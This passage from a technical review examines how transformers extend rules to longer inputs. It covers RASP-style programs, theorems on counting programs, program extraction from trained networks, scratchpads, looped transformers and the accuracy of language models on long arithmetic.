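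The experiment also doesn't test larger numbers. The network's only inputs are the numbers from 0 to 112, each a separate token with its own learned vector, so the held-out pairs are only new combinations of tokens seen in training. The network can't be tested on the remainder of 200 + 50 after division by 113, because there is no token for 200. If someone added one, its vector would start at random, not at the right place on each circle.

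It is unclear whether grokking moves a network to a shorter description. The trigonometric formula is shorter than a table, but *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) found that the weights of networks that have grokked are very hard to compress. Standard methods, such as removing small weights or replacing each weight matrix with a simpler approximation, destroyed the network's accuracy. Even scaling the weights by 5% reduced accuracy to chance. But these methods can exploit only certain kinds of regularity, which may not include an arrangement of numbers around circles. Shaw and colleagues point out more generally that any practical measure of description length may miss patterns that another would detect.

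### Tests of a preference for parts

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine whether training favours solutions made of separate parts. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this in residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input, as in a transformer. Jacot measures a function's complexity by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates it. The theory covers hard functions, for which halving the error can take more than four times as many gates.

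For these functions, Jacot proves that the complexity of a sum is at most a constant times the total complexity of its parts, however many parts there are. Jacot also defines a penalty on the network's weights that tracks circuit size. Minimising it gives a circuit whose number of gates is at most about the square of the smallest possible number, so a task that needs 1,000 gates might get a circuit of up to a million. If a network could learn such a sum one circuit at a time, as in the calculation with two parts of 10 choices, it would not have to find all the parts at once. But Jacot has not proved that gradient descent finds these small circuits, and leaves that to future work. A circuit also takes a fixed number of input bits, so its size doesn't predict what happens on longer inputs.

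Experiments suggest that any preference for one solution over another depends heavily on the training set-up. *Learning the identity* (2026) studied small networks that had to return their input unchanged. The obvious solution is for every layer to leave the input unchanged, but some networks learned two functions that each changed the input and cancelled out when combined. Random variation in the training steps influenced which pair they learned.

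*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) counted how many random starting points led to a compositional solution, in which parts of the network correspond to parts of the task. The share was highest at one combination of width and depth, and fell when either was increased or decreased. At every size, compositional solutions were flatter than the others, meaning that small changes to the weights increased the loss less. Flatness was evidently not enough to make these solutions equally common at all sizes, although researchers often expect gradient descent to end up in flat regions.

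Dividing a task by hand can help a great deal when data is scarce. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) compared two ways to train networks to compute the last digit of a × b + c × d. The first trained a single network on 160 examples of the whole calculation. The second trained one network on 80 examples of multiplication and another on 80 examples of addition, then connected them. The single network failed in every run. The pair succeeded in all ten runs with stronger weight decay and in four with weaker weight decay.

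The study attributes the difference to how much of each task the examples covered. Ten digits give only 100 possible products, so 80 examples can include most of them, while the whole calculation has 10,000 possible inputs. The single network learned the complete rule when it had enough examples and enough weight decay, so gradient descent could reach that solution without anyone dividing the task.

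## Measuring simplicity in the operations of a transformer

In Python, `sum(bits)%2` computes parity in eleven characters, yet transformers trained on parity usually fail on strings longer than those in training. One reason may be that Python adds up the bits one at a time, while a transformer can't repeat a step as many times as the input requires. If we wrote each rule in operations that a transformer can carry out directly, the length of the program might better predict what the network learns.

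### A program for counting letters

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A RASP program takes a sequence and computes a new value for each position. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations move information between positions, as an attention head does: `select` chooses which positions each one reads from, and `aggregate` averages the values found there. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

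The program below counts how often each letter of "hello" occurs in the word. Attention computes averages, not totals, so the program puts a start marker, ^, before the word and calculates each count from the marker's share of the attention.

| Line of the program | Result for h, e, l, l, o | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `sel = select(tokens, tokens, ==) or select(tokens, "^", ==)` | Each letter selects its own copies and the marker | Attention scores |
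| `share = aggregate(sel, 1 if tokens == "^" else 0)` | 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 | Attention's weighted average |
| `count = 1/share - 1` | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 | MLP |

The letter l selects three positions, so the marker gets a third of the weight and the count is 3 − 1 = 2. The same three lines work for a word of any length, as long as the MLP can compute the last line accurately. In a language model, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, the program would give running counts of 1, 1, 1, 2, 1.

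Parity is easy to write in RASP, even though RASP has no loops, because one elementwise operation can apply any function to a count, including a test for whether it is odd. A network may be unable to learn that function for large counts, so a task with a short RASP program may still be hard to learn.

### Which tasks have short programs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a restricted version of RASP called RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable". Its numbers must fit in eight bits. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions. Halving a position is ruled out, for example, because a network that has learned to halve positions up to 20 has no obvious way to halve position 50.

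They conjectured that a transformer trained until it is nearly perfect on its training distribution is likely to work on longer inputs too if three conditions hold. First, a single transformer can represent the rule at all lengths. Second, the rule has a simple RASP-L program. Third, the training data is varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it but fails on other inputs. Cases like the leap years don't meet the third condition, because a shorter rule fits all the training data.

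Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture on four tasks for which they could write a simple program and three for which they could not.

| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another (2, 5 → 2, 3, 4, 5) | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Perfect with at least ten extra symbols |
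| Copy a string with no repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort a list | Yes | Strong at 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a string made of two symbols | No | Failed |
| Add two numbers | No | No better than chance with five extra digits |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with five extra bits |

The two copying tasks show why the program matters more than how hard a task seems to us. If no symbol repeats, the network can search the original string for the symbol it just wrote and write the one after it. In a string such as abaab, an a is sometimes followed by b and sometimes by a, so the network has to keep track of its exact position.

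Variety in the length of the training sequences also mattered. Networks trained to count from one number to another did not generalize to longer sequences at all when every training sequence had the same length.

A program for addition is short in Python but long in RASP-L. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the inputs. A Python loop can start at the right and carry. A transformer that writes the answer from left to right must work out all the carries before writing the first digit. It could do this in parallel by finding, for each place, the nearest place to the right whose digits don't add up to 9. A carry arrives if those digits add up to 10 or more. Here the tens and hundreds both add up to 9 and the units to 10, so a carry reaches the thousands.

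Zhou and colleagues wrote a RASP-L program for addition in the usual order, but it is long and needs a label on every digit to mark that digit's place. Networks trained with such labels extended to longer random sums, where most carries are short, but failed on 50-digit sums with longer carries than they had seen in training.

Another experiment compared RASP-L with a different measure of simplicity. The task was to decide whether all of 20 bits were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so checking all 20 bits and checking only the first 15 gave the same answers. One theory predicts that a network learns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data, which here ignores the last five bits. In RASP-L, searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line, and leaving out the last five bits would make the program longer. The trained transformer was right on every test string,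 including those with a 0 among the last five bits.

Zhou and colleagues add that the result does not hold for MLPs, which is a good reason to measure simplicity separately for each architecture.

Finding the shortest RASP-L program that fits a training set is probably intractable, so one usually can't check the condition about varied data in advance. RASP-L also lacks a complete formal definition, so failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

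### A guarantee for counting programs

Huang, Yang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem using a more precise language, C-RASP, or "counting RASP". *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for studying what the kind of transformer used in language models can do. A C-RASP program tests yes-or-no conditions at each position and counts the positions so far where a condition holds. It can add, subtract and compare these counts. For example, to check whether brackets balance, it tests whether closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and whether the two totals are equal at the end.

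C-RASP cannot take remainders, and Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity for strings of every length. They proved the same for a memory cell that must return the last value written to it, however long ago that was.

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du et al., 2026) uses an example to show why counting actions isn't always enough to keep track of a state. Each step of a plan either adds a red ball to a bag or removes all the red balls from it. If a ball can be added only when the bag has none, and removal is allowed only when it has one, additions minus removals shows whether the bag contains a red ball. Without these restrictions, "add, add, remove" leaves no red ball and "add, remove, add" leaves one, although both have two additions and one removal. Sarrof and colleagues used this kind of analysis to predict which planning problems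 would let transformers learn to check plans longer than those in training, and the results of their experiments matched the predictions.

The theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each n, it considers all transformers with room for n tokens that give the right answer on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one, Tₙ, whose penalty R(Tₙ) is within 1/n of the lowest possible. R adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the sizes and ranks of various weight matrices, and a term for attention scores that depend only on position. The last term discourages attention between positions too far apart to occur together in training.

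Suppose a single idealised transformer of unlimited length can compute the target rule, using positions only to look a limited distance back or to follow a repeating pattern. Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that Tₙ is then correct on all inputs of up to n tokens once n is large enough. Every C-RASP program can be converted into such a transformer.

The proof works by elimination. The correct algorithm has a finite penalty, so the learner never has to accept an algorithm with a much higher one. Only finitely many algorithms have penalties below that limit, and each wrong one fails at some finite input length. Once the training inputs reach the longest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain. In the doubling example, 2n mod 200 is ruled out as soon as training includes n = 100. The correct algorithm therefore needs only a finite penalty, whereas Ge and colleagues' guarantee requires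 the right model to be the simplest one that fits.

No single transformer of this kind exists for copying arbitrary strings or for addition. Suppose the second half of an input should repeat the N random bits in the first half. Checking this requires passing all N bits from the first half to the second, but the idealised transformer can pass at most C log N bits, where C is fixed. With logarithms to base 2, C would have to be about 100 for N = 1,000 and about 50,000 for N = 1,000,000. The learner can still find a network for each length, but the penalty grows without limit.

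Real training differs from the idealised version. A network trains on only a tiny sample of the about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits. Gradient descent may not find the best network, and the usual training objective doesn't include the penalty R. Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary initial weights keep the term for positions small in wide networks, but that term is only part of R. The theorem also applies only to transformers with learned position encodings or none, while most current language models encode positions differently.

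Even so, the theory's predictions matched the results of experiments. Huang, Yang and colleagues studied 17 simple languages, found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The networks extended to the longer strings on the 13 languages but not on the other four. However, the researchers tried different network sizes and settings until one worked well on lengths up to 100, so the experiment tested whether some network could extend rather than whether a typical one would.

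### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem gives no estimate of how large n has to be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, October 2025) gave the first estimates for this setting, using idealised transformers with one or two layers. The proof finds a short substitute for every long string. If a head averages over the whole input, a million symbols, 30% of them a's, affect it the same way as ten symbols with three a's. So two networks that agree on all short strings must nearly agree on long ones. Long strings have no such substitutes for parity, because one extra 1 reverses the answer while barely changing the share of 1s.

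For one layer, a sufficient training length is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε²

Here p is the number of bits of precision, and γ is the smallest difference between two unequal attention scores. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of any repeating pattern of positions, S is the number of symbols, τ is how far back exact positions matter, and ε is the acceptable error. The first expression is about 65,000 tokens when p = 16 and γ = 1, and about 4 billion when γ = 0.5 instead. Doubling Δ multiplies the second expression by 128.

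These are upper limits, and Izzo and colleagues expect shorter inputs to be enough in many cases. In one experiment, networks had to average the bits at every second position, every third position, or at wider spacings. The error levelled off as the test inputs got longer. It settled at a lower value when the networks had trained on longer inputs, and at a higher value when the averaged bits were farther apart.

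Yang and colleagues proved in March 2026 that no such formula can exist for C-RASP in general. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient training length from a program's size, we could decide whether the program accepts at least one string by testing every string up to that length. But Yang and colleagues can turn any system of equations in whole numbers, such as x × y = z, into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of x's, y's and z's in it are a solution. No algorithm can decide for every such system whether it has a solution (Hilbert's tenth problem).

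Even the exponential lengths that are enough at fixed precision require a vast amount of data, since there are about 10³⁰⁸ bit strings of length 1,024. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is enough to train on far fewer strings, those with a short compressed description, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b". The number of these strings grows only exponentially with program size. But random data almost never contains such strings, so an ordinary training set would miss most of them.

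Zetzsche and colleagues also address an apparent counterexample to the theory, the task of recognising strings that contain an even number of a's, up to a maximum of k. For any fixed k, a C-RASP program can do this by checking whether the number of a's is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to k. Yet transformers fail to generalise beyond their training data on this task even for k = 50.

They propose that the size of the program explains the difference. The program grows with k, and their upper limit on the number of training strings needed grows exponentially with k. Checking for more than 50 a's needs only one comparison with a number that takes six binary digits, and transformers extended much better on tasks like this. The list of even totals is in effect the lookup table that Liu and colleagues described for parity. The length of a program therefore matters as well as its existence, as Zhou and colleagues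 had conjectured. The exponential figure is only an upper limit, though, so it doesn't prove that the task with k = 50 needs that many strings.

### Extracting programs from trained networks

A network can generalize to longer inputs without running the short program a person would write for the task. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues looked for such programs inside trained transformers. They first rewrote each network as a program in their own dialect, D-RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer norm, which rescales the activity. For deep networks, the translation is also very long. A one-layer network became 56 lines, and a four-layer network became 16,201,616.

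The second step removes every part of the program that has little effect on the output. It then replaces the remaining matrices, where possible, with standard operations such as "select the same token". The researchers accept the result if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs up to length 150, three times the maximum training length. Both networks above, which had learned to find the most frequent symbol, shrank to equivalent three-line programs that count the symbols with one attention step and choose the most frequent one.

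On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalized, meaning it kept matching the rule beyond its training. In the main comparison, every network that generalized on these tasks yielded a program, and none of the others did. The networks also generalized on 14 of 17 simple languages, and nine of those 14 yielded programs. The three languages on which they failed to generalize yielded none.

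This is good evidence that many networks that extend the rule beyond training run short programs. But a failed extraction does not prove that a network has no short program. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep but failed for brackets nested up to 3 deep, even though that network extended the rule perfectly. It failed because the layer norm had no adequate linear replacement.

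Requiring the program to match the network up to length 150 also makes extraction harder for networks that fail beyond length 50, because the program has to reproduce their errors. To check this, the researchers took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on the training lengths but did badly on long inputs, and required a match only up to length 50. Three could now be simplified, but the simplified versions no longer matched the networks on longer inputs, so they couldn't explain why the networks failed there. The other three still couldn't be simplified, which suggests that some networks compute a simple rule by a complicated method even where they are right.

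### One task, ten seeds

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of the eight tasks, varying only the seed. In the table, a network counts as extending if it was more than 90% accurate on lengths from 101 to 150.

| Task | Extended | Yielded a program |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent of many symbols | 10 | 10 |
| More frequent of two bits | 10 | 10 |
| The same for three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
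| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 |
| Copy, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 |
| Copy, no repeated pair of symbols | 10 | 7 |
| Copy backwards, no repeated symbol | 8 | 9 |

The researchers extracted a fairly short program for each of these tasks from at least one network, yet only one of the ten networks learned to count beyond the training lengths. The length of a task's shortest program is the same for all ten seeds, so it helps to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs, but not which training runs will succeed. Sorting also has a short program, and some of Gatmiry and colleagues' seeds still failed on long lists.

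Random seeds matter for addition too. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports that some networks became nearly perfect at adding 100-digit numbers while others with the same design did much worse. The differences probably came from both the initial weights and the order of the training data.

The stage of training can matter as much as the seed. One network that learned to copy strings without repeated symbols was 99.4% accurate on the training lengths after 1,300 steps, but only 50.8% accurate on lengths from 101 to 150. After 1,400 steps, its accuracy was 99.9% on the training lengths and 81.0% on the longer strings. By the end of training, these figures were 100% and 99.1%.

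Extracted programs vary between seeds, and the networks that yield one are mostly those that extend beyond the training lengths. But at least three networks in the table yielded a program without extending, and at least three extended without yielding one. The test also uses the network's answers at lengths up to 150, so it doesn't predict from the training lengths alone whether a network will extend. When the researchers used only the training lengths, three of the six networks that failed to extend still passed the first stage of simplification, so passing that stage doesn't show that a network will extend.

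## Changing the data, the architecture or the output to get the general rule

Comparing seeds shows which networks extend a rule beyond training, but not why. To find a cause, researchers can change one part of the training and keep the task the same. If in-distribution accuracy was already near 100% and only accuracy outside the distribution improves, the change has affected how the network extends the rule, not how well it fits the training data.

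### Adding the missing examples

*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) trains a restricted kind of transformer that can be converted into a readable Python program. In one task, the network must replace each number in a list with how often it occurs there, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. The lists contain up to seven numbers, each from 0 to 5.

One program was right on every list in a random test. The researchers then used a solver, software that searches for inputs that violate a given condition, and found that the program failed on a list of seven 4s, answering six at every position instead of seven. Its code showed that it had counted the 4s correctly, but its output labels, which come from the training answers, ran only from one to six because no training list had contained seven copies of a number.

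Random sampling rarely produces such a list. If the six numbers are equally likely, all seven entries in a list are the same with probability 6 × (1/6)⁷, or 1 in 46,656. A test set drawn the same way as the training set will usually lack such lists too. The researchers had also picked this program as the best of 240 trained networks, which makes its perfect test score less surprising.

They then ran a second network of the same design on all 335,922 possible lists. It failed on 42, made up of all six lists that contain seven copies of a number and 36 of the 216 that contain six. Six was one of its labels, so the missing label explains only some of the failures. A test of 2,000 lists drawn uniformly at random from all possible lists has a 78% chance of including none of the 42, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 24,000 lists. In general, a perfect score on n random inputs rules out,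 with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/n.

To test whether the data had caused the failures, Lee and colleagues retrained the network with 45% of its examples built to contain many copies of one number. Five networks with different seeds then answered all 335,922 lists correctly. In one of them, the researchers traced the answer for seven 4s and found the same counting operations as in the earlier programs. The retrained program gave the right answer because it weighted those counts differently when choosing a label. It still has no label for eight, so it cannot handle a list of eight 4s.

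The same approach mostly failed for sorting. Five networks trained on ordinary lists made an average of 11 errors on the 19,530 possible lists of up to six numbers from 0 to 4. Adding lists with many repeated numbers to the training data fixed all the errors on lists of six identical numbers but raised the average to 48. The added lists may have displaced too many different lists from the training data. The researchers retrained about 30 networks with various mixtures of lists and report only one that sorted every list.

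In a third task, the network had to rank numbers by how often they occur. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1. One program answered 4, 4, 1, and a larger one, trained on more data with many more ties, answered 4, 1, 1. Both programs computed a correct count, but that count lowered the right answer's score in the final sum.

Checking every input is possible only when there are few of them. Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible lists by six, so there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ lists of up to 20 numbers. Solvers can avoid running every input, but they are slow too. On a related counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes to check lists of six numbers and did not finish checking lists of seven within eight hours.

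### Writing out the steps

The parity networks of Liu and colleagues seemed to count the 1s and look up the answer for that total, which failed for totals that were rare in training. The researchers also trained a transformer whose attention favoured recent tokens and gave it a *scratchpad*, where it wrote down the state after each symbol and could use what it had written. This network stayed perfectly accurate on longer strings and on strings with unusual shares of 1s.

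The ordinary transformers had also received the correct state at every position as a training label, so the labels cannot explain the difference. But those transformers could not use their own earlier answers. When the previous state is written down, the network only has to learn the same four cases as a recurrent network. The experiment changed both the output and the attention, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

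*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested the effect of the written steps by erasing them. Small transformers that combined a sequence of moves, as in tracking permutations, were right at every input length with their written steps but fell to chance without them. Open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also fell to the baseline without those steps on a version of the task in ordinary language.

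But writing out the steps doesn't always let a network solve problems longer than those it trained on. *PAR* describes a language model with half a billion weights that learned to write down the order of five objects after every move. It trained on problems of up to 32 moves and was perfect at 32. Its accuracy fell to 35.6% at 64 moves, 3.1% at 128 and 0.8% at 256, which is chance level. Applying one move to a written state is easy, but the network also has to find the right move in a text that gets longer as the number of moves grows.

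*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of this difficulty. It studies a transformer with one attention layer and no positional encoding that learns to work through chains of statements such as a = −1, b = +a, c = −b. At each step, the transformer must attend to the latest value and to the statement that uses it.

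How long a problem the network can solve depends on the kind of action in each statement. On a dial with six positions, exactly one rotation takes position 2 to position 5, whereas 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects move the first object to third place. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that training makes attention sharp for actions like rotations, so a network trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. With permutations, some of the attention goes to other statements, and the network can solve problems only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Their experiments with a six-position cycle and with permutations of five objects showed the same difference.

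A network can provably overcome this limit by training on its own answers. At each stage, it learns from its written solutions at one length and can then solve problems twice as long. Eight doublings take it from length 4 to length 1,024. This works only if the network's solutions are correct at each stage, because it has no other source of labels.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* proves a related limit for transformers with a fixed set of tokens and standard positional encodings. If they must learn to extend their written steps to longer problems, they cannot solve anything outside TC⁰, the circuit class that probably excludes tracking five objects. The limit no longer applies if the vocabulary can grow with the problem. The main obstacles are copying text repeatedly and finding the last occurrence of an item. In experiments, adding signpost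 tokens and recording changes in value helped networks extend to longer problems.

Writing out a long solution can even make a model perform worse. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some models wrote a proof first and others answered directly. All of them trained on statements with proofs up to the median length for their type, then had to judge statements with longer proofs. Writing proofs generally helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. It worsened performance on versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two), whose proofs can be extremely long. On these, the largest model did up to 50 percentage points better when it answered directly.

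The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, but on long problems many never reached an answer. A direct answer only has to be "true" or "false", so a heuristic can score well without a proof. The models that wrote proofs also gave some correct answers without a valid proof.

### Limiting what each step can use

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, proves that if each step can attend to all the earlier ones, no finite set of tests can guarantee that a network will stay correct. For any set of tests, Mohsenvand constructs a network that passes them all and fails on a longer run. The network looks up the right next state, which gives that state's score a lead of R over the wrong one. An extra attention head adds this amount to the wrong state's score:

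4Rk / (eᶜ + n)

Here n is the number of tokens so far, k is how many of them are inputs, and c is a constant. If half the tokens are inputs, the expression equals 2Rn / (eᶜ + n), which exceeds R once n is greater than eᶜ. So if c is large enough, the first error occurs at a length beyond the longest test.

Mohsenvand's own system avoids the problem by hiding earlier steps from the network. An ordinary program keeps the numbers on a grid and shows the network three cells at a time, such as two digits and a carry. The network returns the result for that column, and nothing else passes from one step to the next. When adding, the carry cell is blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is blank or one of ten digits, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 cases. A network that gets all of them right can add numbers of any length.

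With multiplication, division and square roots, there are 2,446 cases. The network, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is a small model that processes text and images. It passed only 12 cases before Mohsenvand trained it on them, and it passed all of them afterwards. The exhaustive check by Lee and colleagues covered lists of up to seven numbers, while this one covers infinitely many inputs with far fewer tests. But the surrounding program, not the network, lays out the numbers and selects the cells, and the guarantee assumes that this program is correct.

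### Reusing the same layers

A *looped transformer* applies the same layers repeatedly, so its depth can grow with the problem without adding weights. It can work step by step, like a recurrent network, while keeping the intermediate results in its internal vectors instead of writing them out. More loops don't help by themselves, because a correct final answer doesn't specify what each loop should compute.

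*PAR*, published in October 2026, proposes that the result of loop k should match the state of the task after k moves. The researchers split the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B into three groups of eight and looped the middle group. The first group prepares the input, and the last can produce an answer after any loop. After every loop, they rescaled each token's vector to the size it had after the first loop.

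The network trained on up to 32 moves of five objects. At 512 moves, its mean accuracy over six seeds was 95.5%. The same language model scored 0.8% when it wrote out its steps. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' transformer, which has feedback between tokens, scored 55.7% at 512 moves.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers trained networks with only one of the two changes, using problems of up to 16 moves. They then tested the networks on which of the five objects was in a given box after 256 moves. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each range in the table covers three seeds.

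| Training target | Vector size free to change | Vector size held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, after the last loop | 15% | 19% to 36% |
| State after k moves, at loop k | 20% | 99% to 100% |

Neither change was enough alone. The target gives each loop a definite task, and the fixed size keeps small changes from building up. If each loop lengthened a vector by 1%, the vector would be 17% longer after 16 loops but nearly 13 times as long after 256, far longer than any the layers had processed in training.

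Earlier training also influenced which mechanism the network learned, as the initial weights did for the sorting networks. In a version where each move rotated three of the objects, networks that started from the original language model generalized to 16 times the training length. Networks that started from a model already able to solve 16 moves in a single pass generalized to only about 1.4 times that length. According to *PAR*, these networks kept their single-pass method and never learned to advance one move at a time. A heuristic that is accurate on the training distribution can therefore prevent a network from learning the general method.

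The looped network must also stop at the right time. If it continues after the last move, its answer deteriorates within a few loops. When the researchers trained it to signal that it had finished, its accuracy at 512 moves was 92.9%, compared with 93.2% when they supplied the correct number of loops. Training it to hold the final answer during extra loops reduced accuracy to below 1%.

The correct state after each move is easy to generate for artificial tasks but often missing from real data. The first k moves of a problem form a shorter problem, so the researchers also trained a network to match its own answers to these shorter problems. Given labels for only the final answers, this network reached 85% at 256 moves.

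The method is less reliable in larger models. With seven billion weights, one of three training runs was perfect at 256 moves, but the mean of the three was 80.7%. The method also did not help much with finding whether two points in a network of links are connected. That task allows many paths to be explored at once, and it has no single correct state for each loop to match.

### Exact calculation in current language models

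When language models answer without written steps, their errors resemble those of small networks. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small open models on multiplication this way. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of products right when both numbers had two digits, but only 0.8% when one had three digits and the other four. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. These errors would be expected if the model tracked approximate size and parity more reliably than exact digits, as periodic features would allow. But models from two other families did not show this pattern, and the researchers did not trace the computation.

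Larger models can do more without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long people take on tasks that a model completes half the time without intermediate steps. The estimate rose from about 0.9 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, though the GPT-5.5 figure could be anywhere from 0.8 to 62 minutes. These are general tasks, so the figures don't show how long an exact calculation the models can do this way.

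In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. All became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The models either shifted one number relative to the other or got a *close carry* wrong, by carrying from a column that added up to 9 or failing to carry from one that added up to 10.

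The close-carry errors looked largely random and independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About 19% of columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 100-digit sum has about 19. With a 1% error rate, the model would get every close carry right in 83% of 100-digit sums but only 15% of 1,000-digit sums. A model can therefore fail on most long sums while applying the right rule in nearly every column.

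In October 2026, Mohsenvand gave newer models 220 sums and products and let them write out their reasoning. Three leading models got every product right, including those of two 20-digit numbers, and every sum of up to 100 digits. The table shows how many sums, out of 20 at each length, each of four models got right.

| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
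| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 |

Most of the errors by Gemini and DeepSeek happened because they ran out of the 32,768 tokens allowed. The errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete answers that looked correct. If GPT-6.1 Sol's only mistakes were close carries, 19 correct sums out of 20 at 1,000 digits would mean it got about one close carry in 3,700 wrong. This is a rough estimate from few sums, and some wrong answers differed from the right one in hundreds of digits, so they involved more than one missed carry.

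Written reasoning did not help every model. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220 problems without written reasoning and three with it, because the model nearly always ran out of tokens when reasoning. The same model solved all 220 after training on Mohsenvand's three-cell steps, with the surrounding program guiding it.

Running code corrects most addition errors. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code still made mistakes when it failed to run the code or copied the result incorrectly. Repeating each step can also reduce errors. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used this method when a language model computed MD5, a function that turns any file into a 128-bit code. The computation took 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier ones. If each step had a 1% chance of error, a single attempt would succeed 14% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent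 answers at every step would raise this to 94%.

The failures of small networks therefore carry over most clearly to language models that answer directly. With written reasoning, the best models can add far longer numbers than small transformers can, and their remaining errors seem to be occasional slips in long calculations, which usually disappear when the model repeats the calculation. By contrast, a network that lacks an output label or table entry fails every time it needs it, so taking a majority vote does not help. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the language models with written reasoning extend addition beyond their training, because they don't know how long the sums in the training data were.
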